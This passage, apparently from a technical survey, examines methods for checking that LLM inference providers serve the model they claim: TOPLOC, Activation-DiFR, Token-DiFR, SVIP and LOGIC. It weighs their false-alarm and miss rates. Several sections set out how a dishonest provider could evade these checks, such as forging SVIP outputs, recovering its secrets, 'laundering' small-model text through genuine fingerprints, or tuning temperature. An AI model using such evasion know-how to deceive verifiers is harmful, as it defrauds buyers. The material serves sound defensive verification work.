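Ong and colleagues also worry that the check could harm honest providers. A user might search for prompts that cause severe cancellations early in the computation, so that errors build up over a long answer until an honest provider's fingerprint fails. Someone could profit from this if a failed check costs the provider its fee or deposit. When discussing fp8, they suggest that the verifier might estimate from its own run how unstable an answer is and set the limit accordingly. That would help here too, but they leave it to future work.

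### A distance instead of a count

Activation-DiFR, the second of the two methods in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, summarizes the hidden state without picking out its largest values. The provider and verifier agree on a random seed, from which each generates the same matrix P with k rows and D columns. D is the length of the hidden state, at least 4,096 in most current models, and k is much smaller, for example 8 or 32. The rows are random directions at right angles to one another. The provider multiplies its hidden state a by this matrix and sends the result, f = Pa, which has only k numbers. The verifier does the same with its own hidden state â and computes the distance between the two results:

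d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the provider's hidden state is (3, 4) and the single random direction is (0.6, 0.8). The fingerprint is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A verifier with a similar hidden state, (3.1, 3.9), gets a similar fingerprint, 4.98. But a hidden state of (3.8, 3.4) also gives exactly 5, although it is one unit away from the provider's, because the multiplication loses any difference perpendicular to the random direction.

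More directions make such a coincidence unlikely. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections approximately preserve distances between vectors when k is large enough. On average, the squared distance between two fingerprints is k/D times the squared distance between the full hidden states. A single measurement is imprecise when k is small, but the verifier can average the distances over several tokens.

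Unlike TOPLOC's count of mismatches, d responds to changes anywhere in the hidden state, including the thousands of values that TOPLOC discards. It also needs no fixed limit, because the verifier sets one from the distances it collects in honest runs on every kind of hardware it accepts.

Karvonen and colleagues object that TOPLOC's single threshold has to work for every model and therefore misses small changes such as quantization. This objection applies more to the threshold than to the fingerprint, because when they gave TOPLOC's values to the same kind of trained classifier that they used for their own method, both methods detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from a handful of tokens.

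### Detection at a fixed rate of false alarms

To compare methods that use different scores, Karvonen and colleagues report the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of cheats caught against the share of honest runs flagged, for every possible limit. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen cheating run scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1.

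The full area under the curve includes impractical limits, such as one that flags 30% of honest providers. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also measure the area only where false alarms stay below 1%, rescaled so that guessing again gives about 0.5. With the usual rescaling, a score of 0.999 means the check catches about 99.8% of cheats on average over that range.

The restriction changes the results a good deal. The hardest model for Karvonen and colleagues was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. When Activation-DiFR used a single token to detect an fp8 KV cache on this model, the full AUC was 0.921, but the restricted AUC was 0.512, barely better than guessing. With 16 tokens, the restricted AUC rose to 0.998. Their main result, an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization from two tokens, uses the full AUC. Under the 1% limit, two tokens gave 0.985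 and four gave 1.0000 after rounding.

The full AUC can be high even when there is nothing to detect. A provider that samples with the wrong seed still computes correct hidden states for the text it returns, yet Activation-DiFR's full AUC for this case was about 0.85. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such results to the classifier partly learning to recognize hardware, because the honest pool mixed several hardware configurations while each cheating provider had only one. Under the 1% limit, the AUC fell to 0.508.

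The same paper compares how much data each method needs to detect an fp8 KV cache when the verifier judges 32 tokens at a time. The figures below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the verifier always on an H200 GPU.

| Restricted AUC to reach | Activation-DiFR, provider on H200 | TOPLOC, provider on H200 | Activation-DiFR, provider on A100 | TOPLOC, provider on A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.156 bytes per token | 0.312 | 1.438 | 7.25 |
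| 0.99 | 0.219 | 0.438 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.281 | 0.562 | 7.25 | 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 30 | 54 |

Activation-DiFR needs half as much data as TOPLOC on matched hardware, and less than a quarter as much at 0.999 on mismatched hardware. Mismatched hardware affects the amount of data needed much more than the choice of method does. Moving the provider from an H200 to an A100 raises Activation-DiFR's requirement at 0.999 about 26-fold, from 0.281 to 7.25 bytes per token, because the noise between the two GPU types, which an honest provider would also produce, hides much of the effect of the compressed cache.

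These byte counts are nominal, because Karvonen and colleagues count one byte for every number sent, whereas TOPLOC's format uses two. In their units, TOPLOC's standard 128 numbers for every 32 tokens come to 4 bytes per token. That is several times what the matched case requires, but less than the mismatched case requires even for an AUC of 0.95, though their test spread the numbers over tokens differently. They also split their training and test data by token, so tokens from the same answer could appear in both sets, which may inflate both methods' results. A real verifier can check more than 32 tokens, and longer answers provide more evidence.

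### How wide the tolerance should be

A limit set from honest runs depends on which runs the verifier accepts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the unmodified Qwen3-30B-A3B in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the chosen tokens differed from the reference about as much as when they compressed the KV cache to fp8. Counting the Hugging Face runs as honest would have hidden the compression they wanted to detect, so they left those runs out of the main analysis. They note that the user has to decide whether such a difference counts as noise or as a departure from what the provider promised.

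One proposal is a simpler way to set the limit. The verifier makes a small change to a reference setup, such as compressing the cache to fp8, and accepts any provider whose results differ from the reference by no more than that change causes. The verifier then doesn't have to collect runs on every GPU type, and the provider knows in advance how much compression the buyer will accept.

A tolerance can allow for differences between hardware from different manufacturers. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) design a network in which strangers run models and check one another. They compared the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090, and found that 30 of 1,024 values (about 3%) had different exponents. When the RTX 5090 ran a quantized version of the model instead, 170 values (about 17%) did. They set their stricter limit for differing exponents at 5%.

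TOPLOC's limit of 38 out of 128 is close to 30%. The two schemes pick their values differently, so the percentages are not directly comparable, and TOPLOC also sets limits on mantissas. Still, the figures may help explain why a limit wide enough for every model and attention implementation fails to detect quantization.

A limit set too close to the honest results can cause an honest provider to fail. Wang and colleagues also require that more than 80% of the values with matching exponents have only small mantissa differences. Their honest run on 1,024 values reached 80.8%, but in a smaller comparison of 64 values the honest share was 78.7%, which would have failed. The quantized model reached only 24%, so they could set this limit much lower and still reject that model.

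The verifier could use much less tolerance if it could predict the rounding differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces these differences to their causes and reports predicting the exact outputs of runs on four NVIDIA GPU types, the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. The differences then become evidence of which hardware and software the provider used. If this works on the large and varied setups that commercial providers run, exact comparison would no longer require identical machines.

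### TOPLOC in use

TOPLOC has had at least one substantial trial outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. In this kind of training, the model writes many answers to mathematics and programming problems, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Volunteers around the world generated the answers on their GPUs, and the company did the training on a cluster it trusted. A volunteer who substituted a model that needed less computing power would have put the wrong model's answers into the training data.

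Each volunteer's machine, or node, built TOPLOC fingerprints as it generated text. Its CPU did this work while the GPU generated the next tokens, so generation slowed by only about 1%. Trusted validators then re-ran a random sample of the submitted answers by prefill, usually within a minute. If a file failed, the network expelled the node that sent it and imposed a financial penalty.

Before generating anything, each node in the system downloaded 62 GB of updated weights and compared their ordinary SHA-256 hash with the one the training cluster published. The comparison needed no tolerance because unaltered copies of a file are identical.

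The validators needed more than the fingerprints, because a node could have cheated in ways that leave the hidden states correct for the text submitted. Jaghouar and colleagues added several checks:

- **Early stopping:** Long answers cost more to generate, so a node might cut them short. An answer had to reach the maximum length or finish with the model's end token, and the model had to give that end token a probability above 0.1.
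- **Unlikely tokens:** If a smaller model writes the text and the claimed model only reads it, the claimed model assigns some of the tokens probabilities near zero. The validators looked for this second cluster, beside the usual one near 1.
- **Choice of problems:** A node might pick easy problems or reuse finished ones. The network calculated a seed from the node's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions, and the seed determined which problems the node had to answer.
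- **Reported scores:** Rewards and similar numbers had to lie within set bounds, and the file had to be in a format that the training software could load.

Jaghouar and colleagues' claim that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models is stronger than Ong and colleagues' own tests support, because those tests found only a thin margin for fp8. The penalties may still have deterred cheating, since volunteers could not know which answers the validators would re-run.

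TOPLOC also requires a verifier with the model's weights and GPUs large enough to run them, both of which the validators in this arrangement had. In Ong and colleagues' measurements on Llama-2-13B, checking a fingerprint took 81 milliseconds, the same as comparing the raw hidden states, which suggests that nearly all the time goes into the reference run. Jaghouar and colleagues say that a validator can check an answer up to 100 times faster than a provider can write it, but that figure compares elapsed time in the most favourable case. On busy GPUs, where providers decode many requests together, the advantage is closer to the three- to fivefold one given earlier.

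Activation-DiFR has the same requirement, and neither method lets outsiders check a model whose weights are secret. Few individual buyers have GPUs that can hold a large model, so most would have to rely on someone else to check. Wang and colleagues criticize TOPLOC for bringing back a trusted party in this way. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a rival scheme, also objects that the verifier has to re-run the model on a GPU.

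## Can a secret test on hidden states replace re-running the model?

*SVIP* (Sun, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, describes a check for users who cannot run the large model. The user runs two small neural networks that together need about 1.4 GB of GPU memory, roughly a hundredth of what the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model need. On an L40S GPU, checking one query to Llama-2-13B took the user 5.6 milliseconds and added 1.7 milliseconds to the provider's work. The times for Llama-3.1-70B were almost the same because the extra networks stay small however large the claimed model is.

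Someone who has the model must first train these networks to recognize its hidden states. The scheme is easiest to understand if we start with a simple version that doesn't work.

### A test without a secret

The provider runs the claimed model on the user's prompt x, which gives the hidden states h(x). A small network, g, compresses these into a vector z, which the provider returns with the answer. The user feeds z into a second network, f, which predicts a label y(x) that the user can also compute directly from the prompt. The provider passes if the prediction matches the label. In Sun's experiment with this version, the label recorded which of the 100 most common tokens appeared in the prompt.

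A platform that runs the scheme trains f and g together, using only the claimed model's hidden states. Any capable model's hidden states encode the words of the prompt, but each model encodes them differently. Because f and g learn the claimed model's encoding, they should make poor predictions from another model's hidden states.

The label depends only on the prompt, which the provider knows. A dishonest provider can use standard optimization software to find a vector z that makes f give the right label, without computing the hidden states. Sun tried this on 10,000 prompts with Llama-2-13B as the claimed model, and the optimized vectors passed 99.90% of the time.

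### Adding a secret to the label

SVIP prevents this by making the label depend on something the provider doesn't know. The platform gives the user a secret s, a string of 48 bits. The provider receives only an embedding of the secret, t(s), which is a vector that another network computes from s. The platform keeps this network to itself. The provider joins the embedding to the hidden states (written ⊕) and returns

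z = g(t(s) ⊕ h(x))

The user computes a label from both the prompt and the secret, and accepts if

‖f(z) − y(x, s)‖ < η

The left side is the distance between the predicted label and the correct one, each a vector of 128 numbers, and η is the tolerance. Suppose labels had only two numbers and η were 1. If the correct label is (1, 2) and f predicts (1.3, 1.6), the distance is 0.5 and the provider passes. If the provider instead made f predict (3, 1), the label for some other secret, the distance would be about 2.2 and the provider would fail.

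The labels also come from a trained network, which replaces the list of common tokens. Training pushes apart the labels that different secrets give for the same prompt. It also keeps the labels of different prompts apart, so that the labels depend on the prompt. In Sun's tests, two secrets gave labels more than η apart at least 99% of the time. For Llama-2-13B, a provider that guessed a secret at random would have a 0.53% chance of getting a label close enough to the correct one.

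With the labelling network fixed, the platform trains f, g and t together to minimize

E[ ℓ( f(g(t(s) ⊕ h(x))), y(x, s) ) ]

Here ℓ measures the error of a prediction, and E is the average over prompts and randomly chosen secrets. h(x) comes only from the claimed model. Sun used 150,000 prompts with four secrets each. The platform can store the hidden states and reuse them, so the large model needs to process each prompt only once.

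### What the accuracy test measured

Sun tested five claimed models with 13 to 70 billion weights against six substitutes with at most 7 billion. The test used 10,000 prompts that had not appeared in training, taken from real chatbot conversations, and paired each prompt with 30 random secrets. As a baseline, a provider ran no model and submitted random numbers as its hidden states.

| Claimed model | False alarms | Misses, across the six substitutes | Misses, random numbers |
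|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 4.41% | 1.75–2.44% | 1.97% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 3.47% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OPT-30B | 3.42% | 0.33–0.83% | 0.05% |
| Falcon-40B | 3.02% | 0.00–0.01% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.13% | 0.81–2.07% | 0.26% |

The false-alarm rates mostly reflect how the platform sets η. It runs the claimed model on a separate set of prompts, measures the distance for each, and sets η at the 95th percentile, so about 5% of honest queries should fail. A higher percentile would flag fewer honest providers but let more substitutes pass. η has to allow for both rounding differences and f's errors in predicting labels, which would occur even if the hidden states matched exactly.

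The low miss rates are weaker evidence than they seem. The substitutes' hidden states have 1,600 to 4,096 numbers per token, while those of the claimed models have 5,120 to 8,192. To match the lengths, Sun multiplied the substitutes' states by a random matrix, which scrambles much of any resemblance between the two models. With Llama-2-13B as the claimed model, random numbers passed about as often as real substitutes did. The results therefore show that f rejects vectors unrelated to the claimed model's hidden states, but they give little evidence about whether f can tell two similar models apart.

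None of the six substitutes was a quantized or fine-tuned copy of a claimed model, which is the kind of substitution a buyer is most likely to encounter. Such a copy produces hidden states that are the right size and close to the originals, and small changes in the input to f and g should usually cause small changes in the prediction. Since η already allows for f's ordinary errors, a mildly quantized copy would probably pass most of the time, though Sun reports no experiment that tests this.

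Honest providers can also fail more often when users ask different kinds of questions. Sun applied the networks and thresholds trained on the chatbot conversations to two other collections, one of toxic prompts and one of short factual questions. For Falcon-40B, the false alarm rate rose from 3.02% to 10.30% on the toxic prompts and 15.98% on the factual questions. The highest miss rate for any pair of models rose to 6.47%. An honest Falcon provider would therefore fail about five times as often on short factual questions as on the chatbot conversations, though Sun considers the increase in errors slight and acceptable.

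A platform that knows what its users ask can train SVIP on similar prompts. When Sun trained and tested SVIP on math problems, and separately on programming problems, the false alarm rate fell to between 1.03% and 2.28%.

*TensorCommitments*, a rival method's paper, gives a much less favourable comparison, listing attack detection rates of 67% for SVIP and 82.59% for TOPLOC. These figures deserve little weight because the same comparison lists 0% for checking raw activations, which the paper elsewhere describes as a high-accuracy upper bound.

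### Combining many queries

With false-alarm rates of 3% to 4%, a single failed query proves little. The user can instead pool B queries and flag the provider only if the share that pass, V̄, falls below a cut-off τ. Let p₁ be the chance that an honest provider passes one query and p₀ the chance that a cheating one does. If the queries are independent, Sun shows that

chance of a false alarm ≤ exp(−2B(p₁ − τ)²)

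chance of a miss ≤ exp(−2B(τ − p₀)²)

When Llama-2-7B replaces Llama-3.1-70B, p₁ is 96.87% and p₀ is 0.81%. With 30 queries and a cut-off of one half, the false-alarm rate is at most about two in a million, and the miss rate is at most about one in two million. Sun also gives a false-alarm rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹, but uses a normal approximation that is unreliable so far from the average. An exact binomial calculation gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is still negligible.

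The independence assumption is harder to defend. One user's prompts tend to resemble each other, so if f does badly on a topic, it may do badly on many of that user's queries. Pooling leaves a wide margin for this, since even at the 16% false-alarm rate for Falcon-40B, a test on 30 otherwise independent queries would fail an honest provider only about three times in a million.

Partial substitution is more difficult to detect. If the provider in the Llama example substitutes on 20% of requests, about 78% of queries still pass, well above a cut-off of one half. A user who knows p₁ and p₀ can estimate the substituted share from the pass rate:

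share = (p₁ − V̄) / (p₁ − p₀)

Sun proposes a more elaborate method, expectation-maximization, which repeatedly estimates the substituted share and both pass rates from the same results. But a list of passes and failures cannot determine all three, because a pass rate of 78% could also come from an honest provider if f does badly on its prompts. The platform would have to fix p₁ and p₀ at values it measured beforehand, and these may not hold for the user's prompts. With the rates from the chatbot conversations, an honest Falcon-40B provider answering short factual questions would appear to have substituted another model on about 13% of requests.

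### How long a secret lasts

A provider could also try to imitate the claimed model's hidden states with an adapter, a small network that converts a substitute's hidden states into vectors resembling those of the claimed model. Sun trained adapters on varying numbers of prompts under a single secret and measured how often their outputs passed the test. For Llama-2-13B, the pass rate stayed below 50% with up to 400 prompts. For Llama-3.1-70B, it stayed below 50% with up to 600 or 800 prompts, depending on the size of the substitute. The proposed defence is to change the secret after 400 to 600 queries.

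A pass rate of 50% is about twenty times the worst rate in the ordinary accuracy test. If the user required at least half of the queries in a batch of 30 to pass, a provider whose adapter passed half the time would survive more than half of all batches. Requiring at least 24 passes would largely solve this. Such a provider would then survive about seven batches in 10,000, while an honest Llama-3.1-70B provider would fail about three in 100,000, again assuming that queries pass or fail independently.

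The limit on queries rests on the weaker assumption that the provider can gather training examples only from queries sent under the current secret. The claimed model's weights are public, and the provider already holds g and the current t(s), so it can compute honest values of z for any number of its own prompts. Changing the secret would then protect the user only to the extent that an adapter trained under one secret fails under the next, which Sun's experiments do not measure.

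The provider might also recover the secret itself by posing as a user, collecting secrets with their embeddings, and training a network to predict a secret from its embedding. Sun tested this network on 1,000 new pairs for each claimed model and counted a success only when it got all 48 bits of the secret right.

| Pairs collected | Secrets recovered, lowest of the five models | Secrets recovered, highest |
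|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 200,000 | 12.4% | 40.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.9% | 92.3% |

Sun again treats anything below 50% as secure and suggests retraining the whole scheme once the platform has used 200,000 secrets. At 400 to 600 queries per secret, the platform could handle 80 to 120 million queries before retraining.

Allowing a 50% success rate is too generous here. A provider that has recovered a secret can compute the labels, so the attack on the simple version works again for every query until the secret changes. At a 40% success rate, two secrets in five would give almost no protection. Pooling 30 queries under one of those secrets would not help, because nearly all the queries would pass.

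The platform could set a much stricter limit. Sun measured retraining at 75 to 85 minutes on one GPU. If the platform retrained after 10,000 secrets, it would do so once every 4 to 6 million queries.

The 200,000 limit is cautious in that it counts every secret the platform has issued, while the provider learns only those sent to accounts it controls. The platform also restricts how quickly a user can obtain new secrets. But the recovery rates come from one fairly simple three-layer network, and a better method might need fewer pairs.

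### The check covers only the prompt

The hidden states in h(x) come from the prompt, so a provider could run the claimed model on the prompt, return a genuine z, and let a smaller model write the answer. It would still need a machine running the claimed model, but only for the prefill. Sun's experiments used very short prompts because the data preparation cut or padded every example to 48 tokens.

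Sun acknowledges that the design uses only the prompt and suggests including the answer's hidden states in future work. TOPLOC's fingerprints already cover the answer. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) makes the related objection that a provider can respond to SVIP's checks using a genuine copy of the claimed model while serving users another model. A later section discusses this problem.

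Sampling at the wrong temperature or cutting the answer short doesn't affect z either. The provider could also add a hidden system prompt when it generates the answer and leave it out when it computes z.

### Who keeps the secrets

SVIP is meant for markets where individuals and small companies sell spare GPU time, and it relies on a platform between these sellers and their users. The platform trains the networks for each claimed model, gives secrets to users and embeddings to providers, and decides when to replace them. Users have to trust the platform not to pass secrets to providers. That trust may be misplaced if the platform earns a commission on providers' sales or has its own GPUs to rent out.

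Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) object to this dependence on a trusted intermediary in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. They also object to training networks for each model and having to keep refreshing the secrets. Their own protocol works directly between provider and verifier, and checks a few randomly chosen steps of the computation against the model's weights.

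The training itself seems fairly quick, though the reported times differ. *TensorCommitments* puts SVIP's training at 261 minutes, about three times Sun's figure for retraining. Either would be short for a platform that handles millions of queries, but the platform has to repeat it for every model it offers.

TOPLOC uses no secret, so anyone with the weights and a large enough GPU can repeat its check, including a provider that wants to contest a failed result. Under SVIP, a provider accused of cheating cannot compute the correct label, so it depends on the user or the platform to confirm that the check failed.

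The platform also needs access to the claimed model, at least long enough to produce the training data. If it keeps that access, it could re-run a random sample of requests and check the answers as well as the prompts. Unlike such sampling, SVIP lets users check every query themselves within milliseconds.

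## Can the sampled tokens themselves serve as evidence?

Fingerprints of hidden states show that the claimed model processed a text, but not that it generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could run the claimed model over any text and send fingerprints that match the reference run. The provider could therefore generate the answers with a small model and use the large one only to compute the fingerprints.

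Whether this saves the provider anything depends on how much faster the claimed model can process a finished answer than generate one. Suppose generating an answer with the claimed model takes 1 unit of processor time, running that model over a finished answer takes 0.25, and generating an answer with a small model takes 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, though 0.25 fits the speed advantage of prefill given earlier. Generating the text with the small model and then running the claimed model over it to get genuine fingerprints takes 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 units, a saving of 65%.

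A provider that cheated this way would save little memory but could still save compute. Karvonen and colleagues argue that it would gain nothing because it would still have to run the correct model, but their own figures for prefill imply that this takes much less compute than decoding with that model. The saving shrinks as the substitute gets closer to the claimed model. If decoding took 1 unit of compute with the claimed model and 0.5 with a 4-bit copy, cheating with the copy would take 0.75 in total, including 0.25 for the prefill. A substitute that took 0.75 or more to decode would save nothing. The provider would therefore save the most with a much smaller model, whose choice of words should differ most from the claimed model's.

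Jaghouar and colleagues had their validators look for tokens to which the claimed model gave almost no probability, but they give no error rates for this check. A more sensitive check has to allow for honest providers that also use a small model to write much of the text.

### When a small model may draft the answer

Song calls the cheat just described "laundering", but treats it as legitimate if every final token follows the claimed model's sampling rule. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, meets this condition. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model processes all of them in one pass. The software then accepts or rejects the proposals from left to right. In an example from *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), the draft model proposes five tokens and the software rejects the fourth. It keeps the first three, discards the other two,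 draws a replacement for the fourth and starts a new round.

With greedy decoding, the software accepts a proposed token if it is the large model's top token. At higher temperatures, it accepts the token with probability min(1, q/p), where p is the probability the draft model gave the token and q is the probability the large model gives it. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement, with each candidate's probability proportional to max(0, q − p).

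Suppose the next word can be "red", "blue" or "green". The draft model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the large model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The software always accepts "blue" and "green" from the draft model, but it accepts "red" only two times in three, because 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. "Red" therefore appears with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The software rejects "red" with probability 0.2 and replaces it with "blue", the only word that has a higher probability under the large model than under the draft model. That raises "blue" from 0.3 to 0.5, so all three words have exactly the large model's probabilities.

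In *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) show that this works for any two sets of probabilities. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compared about 9,200 tokens generated each way from the same 100 prompts and found no detectable difference in their distribution.

An honest provider and a laundering one both run a small draft model and a large model, and both can send genuine fingerprints. In the example, the honest provider replaces one in five of the draft model's proposed tokens, while the laundering provider keeps them all. The verifier therefore has to look at which tokens the provider chose.

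### How the seed determines the token

Sampled tokens are hard to use as evidence because sampling is random. If the claimed model gives a word a 10% chance, seeing that word once is no evidence of cheating. But software produces this randomness from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the draw.

Many serving engines, including vLLM, draw tokens with a method called Gumbel-max sampling. The engine first removes unlikely tokens. One common filter, top-k, keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, and another, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens that together make up a share p of the probability. For every remaining token i, the engine then generates a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise:

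gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

The sampler multiplies each token's noise gᵢ by the temperature T, adds the result to the token's logit ℓᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total, ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly the probability that the ordinary temperature formula gives it. Once the seed has fixed the noise, the choice of token is deterministic.

Take a temperature of 1 and the three words from before, now with these logits and noise values:

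| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Probability without the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 47% |
| blue | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 43% |
| green | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 10% |

The sampler picks "blue". A verifier without the seed would have no reason to reject any of the three words, but one with the seed can tell that only "blue" is correct.

### Token-DiFR's score

Karvonen and colleagues built their main method, Token-DiFR, on this. The verifier runs the claimed model over the provider's finished text, adds the noise from the shared seed, and works out which token it would have picked at each position. The score is the difference between the winning total and the total of the token c that the provider returned:

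δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

In the example, "blue" scores 0, "red" scores 2.2 − 2.1 = 0.1, and "green" scores 2.2 − 0.3 = 1.9. The size of the score matters because rounding can easily reverse a gap of 0.1. If the provider's GPU had computed a logit of 2.07 for "red" and 1.85 for "blue", an honest provider would have output "red". Rounding alone would hardly ever reverse a gap of 1.9.

A token that the verifier's filter removed has no total, so its score is infinite. One such token would make the average infinite, and honest runs produce a few of them when a token lies at the edge of the filter. The verifier therefore caps every score, which is called clipping. The best cap depends on what the verifier is looking for. In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B, 99.9% of scores were below about 0.1. With the cap there, all larger scores count the same, so the average mostly reflects how often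 tokens differ. Karvonen and colleagues found that this suits quantization, which causes many modest differences. For rare bugs, they prefer a cap at the 99.999th percentile, roughly 4 for the same model, so that a few large errors can dominate the average. Choosing the cap well could cut the number of tokens needed to a fifth or less.

The verifier then averages the clipped scores over a batch of tokens and compares the average with a limit. As with Activation-DiFR, it sets the limit from a calibration pool of honest runs. A provider also passes if it matches the reference more closely than the pool does, since only a larger divergence is suspicious.

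### What the experiments found

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 chat prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Each model ran in nine configurations. The reference configuration used vLLM on an H200 GPU at 16-bit precision and a temperature of 1. Four other honest configurations changed the type or number of GPUs or the serving software. Four dishonest ones used 4-bit weights, an fp8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1, or the wrong seed. The researchers report about a million tokens per configuration, though their tables show between 0.4 and 0.8 million for most.

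They say that over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the verifier. Their detailed results show that the figure varies, and that it needs a baseline:

| Configuration | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99% | 99% | 95–99.9% |
| fp8 KV cache | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

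Even with the wrong seed, at least three quarters of tokens match, because the model usually gives one token such a high probability that the noise doesn't change the choice. The evidence comes from the minority of positions where two or more tokens have a real chance of being sampled.

The mismatch rates in the table also help explain how many tokens the check needs. Llama with 4-bit weights picks a different token about 8% of the time, compared with about 1% for honest runs. In 300 tokens, the verifier would expect 24 mismatches from the compressed model and 3 from an honest one, which are easy to tell apart. An fp8 cache would cause about 9, which an honest provider could occasionally reach by chance. With 3,000 tokens, the expected counts are 90 for the fp8 cache and 30 for an honest run, too large a difference to attribute to chance. Karvonen and colleagues report detecting 4-bit weights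 within 300 tokens, while an fp8 cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000.

The result for 300 tokens uses the full AUC, which exceeds 0.999. The restricted AUC, with false alarms below 1%, rises more slowly. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with several honest GPU setups pooled, it develops as follows:

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | fp8 KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
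| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

With the usual rescaling, 0.977 means the check catches about 95% of batches from the 4-bit model. For the fp8 cache, it catches about 44% of batches of 1,000 tokens and 86% of batches of 3,000. Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens because hidden states differ slightly even where the chosen tokens agree.

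The check never detects the higher temperature in this pooled setting, because Qwen3-30B-A3B at a temperature of 1.1 matches the reference on 99% of tokens, while the honest model on an A100 matches on only 97%. A limit loose enough to accept honest output from the A100 therefore also accepts output at the wrong temperature. When the provider and verifier used the same GPU type, software and number of GPUs, honest runs matched on about 99.9% of tokens, and a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

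The ordinary average also missed a simulated bug in the pooled setting. On 1% of tokens, the faulty sampler ignored the probabilities and picked at random between the two highest-scoring tokens. Setting all but the most extreme scores to zero before averaging detected the bug perfectly from 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this approach would also help detect small temperature changes, but they demonstrate it only for the bug.

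All four dishonest configurations in the experiment ran the claimed model itself with altered precision or sampling, so Karvonen and colleagues did not measure how quickly Token-DiFR detects a smaller model substituted for the claimed one. A smaller model's logits should differ more from the claimed model's than a 4-bit copy's do, which ought to make detection easier. The researchers also fitted a separate detector for each kind of cheating. A real verifier wouldn't know which kind to expect, so it would have to run several detectors at once and accept their combined rate of false alarms.

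### Evidence that does not need the seed

If the provider doesn't support seeds, the verifier can still measure how likely the claimed model was to produce the text. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p) over the returned tokens, where p is the probability the claimed model assigns to each token. A different model tends to produce tokens that are less likely under the claimed model, which raises the average.

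In the earlier example, "red" has a cross-entropy of 0.76 and "blue" 0.86, so the wrong word scores slightly better than the right one. Karvonen and colleagues found that cross-entropy needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some changes, including quantization. Average cross-entropy also depends on the subject of the text, because a model predicts a list of consecutive numbers much more confidently than a list of random ones.

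A more serious weakness of cross-entropy is that a dishonest provider can reduce the average by lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens more common. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider that used a compressed Llama-3.1-8B and adjusted its temperature until the average matched that of the honest model. Detectors based on cross-entropy then did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still worked, and its average score for the 4-bit model rose slightly, from 0.04 to 0.05, because the altered temperature also differed from the claimed settings.

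Cross-entropy can be the better measure for detecting an honest mistake. It detected the temperature of 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B that Token-DiFR missed, because a higher temperature directly raises the average cross-entropy. Both measures come from the same reference run, so a verifier can get both with almost no extra computation.

The provider can also send log-probabilities along with the text. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check of this kind from Inference.net, whose network has used up to 10,000 GPUs belonging to other people. For each new token, the provider returns the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which take about 25 to 31 bytes after compression. The verifier recomputes the log-probabilities at ten random positions in the answer and keeps the tokens that appear in both lists. It then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which converts the largest gap between two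 cumulative distributions into a p-value. The provider passes if the p-value is at least 0.95.

This rule uses the p-value as a similarity score, which is unusual. If the two lists were independent samples from one distribution, the p-values for honest providers would spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, and the rule would reject about 95% of those providers. The rule works because an honest provider's list covers the same positions as the verifier's and is nearly identical to it, which pushes the p-value towards 1. The verifier can learn the false-alarm rate only by testing honest providers.

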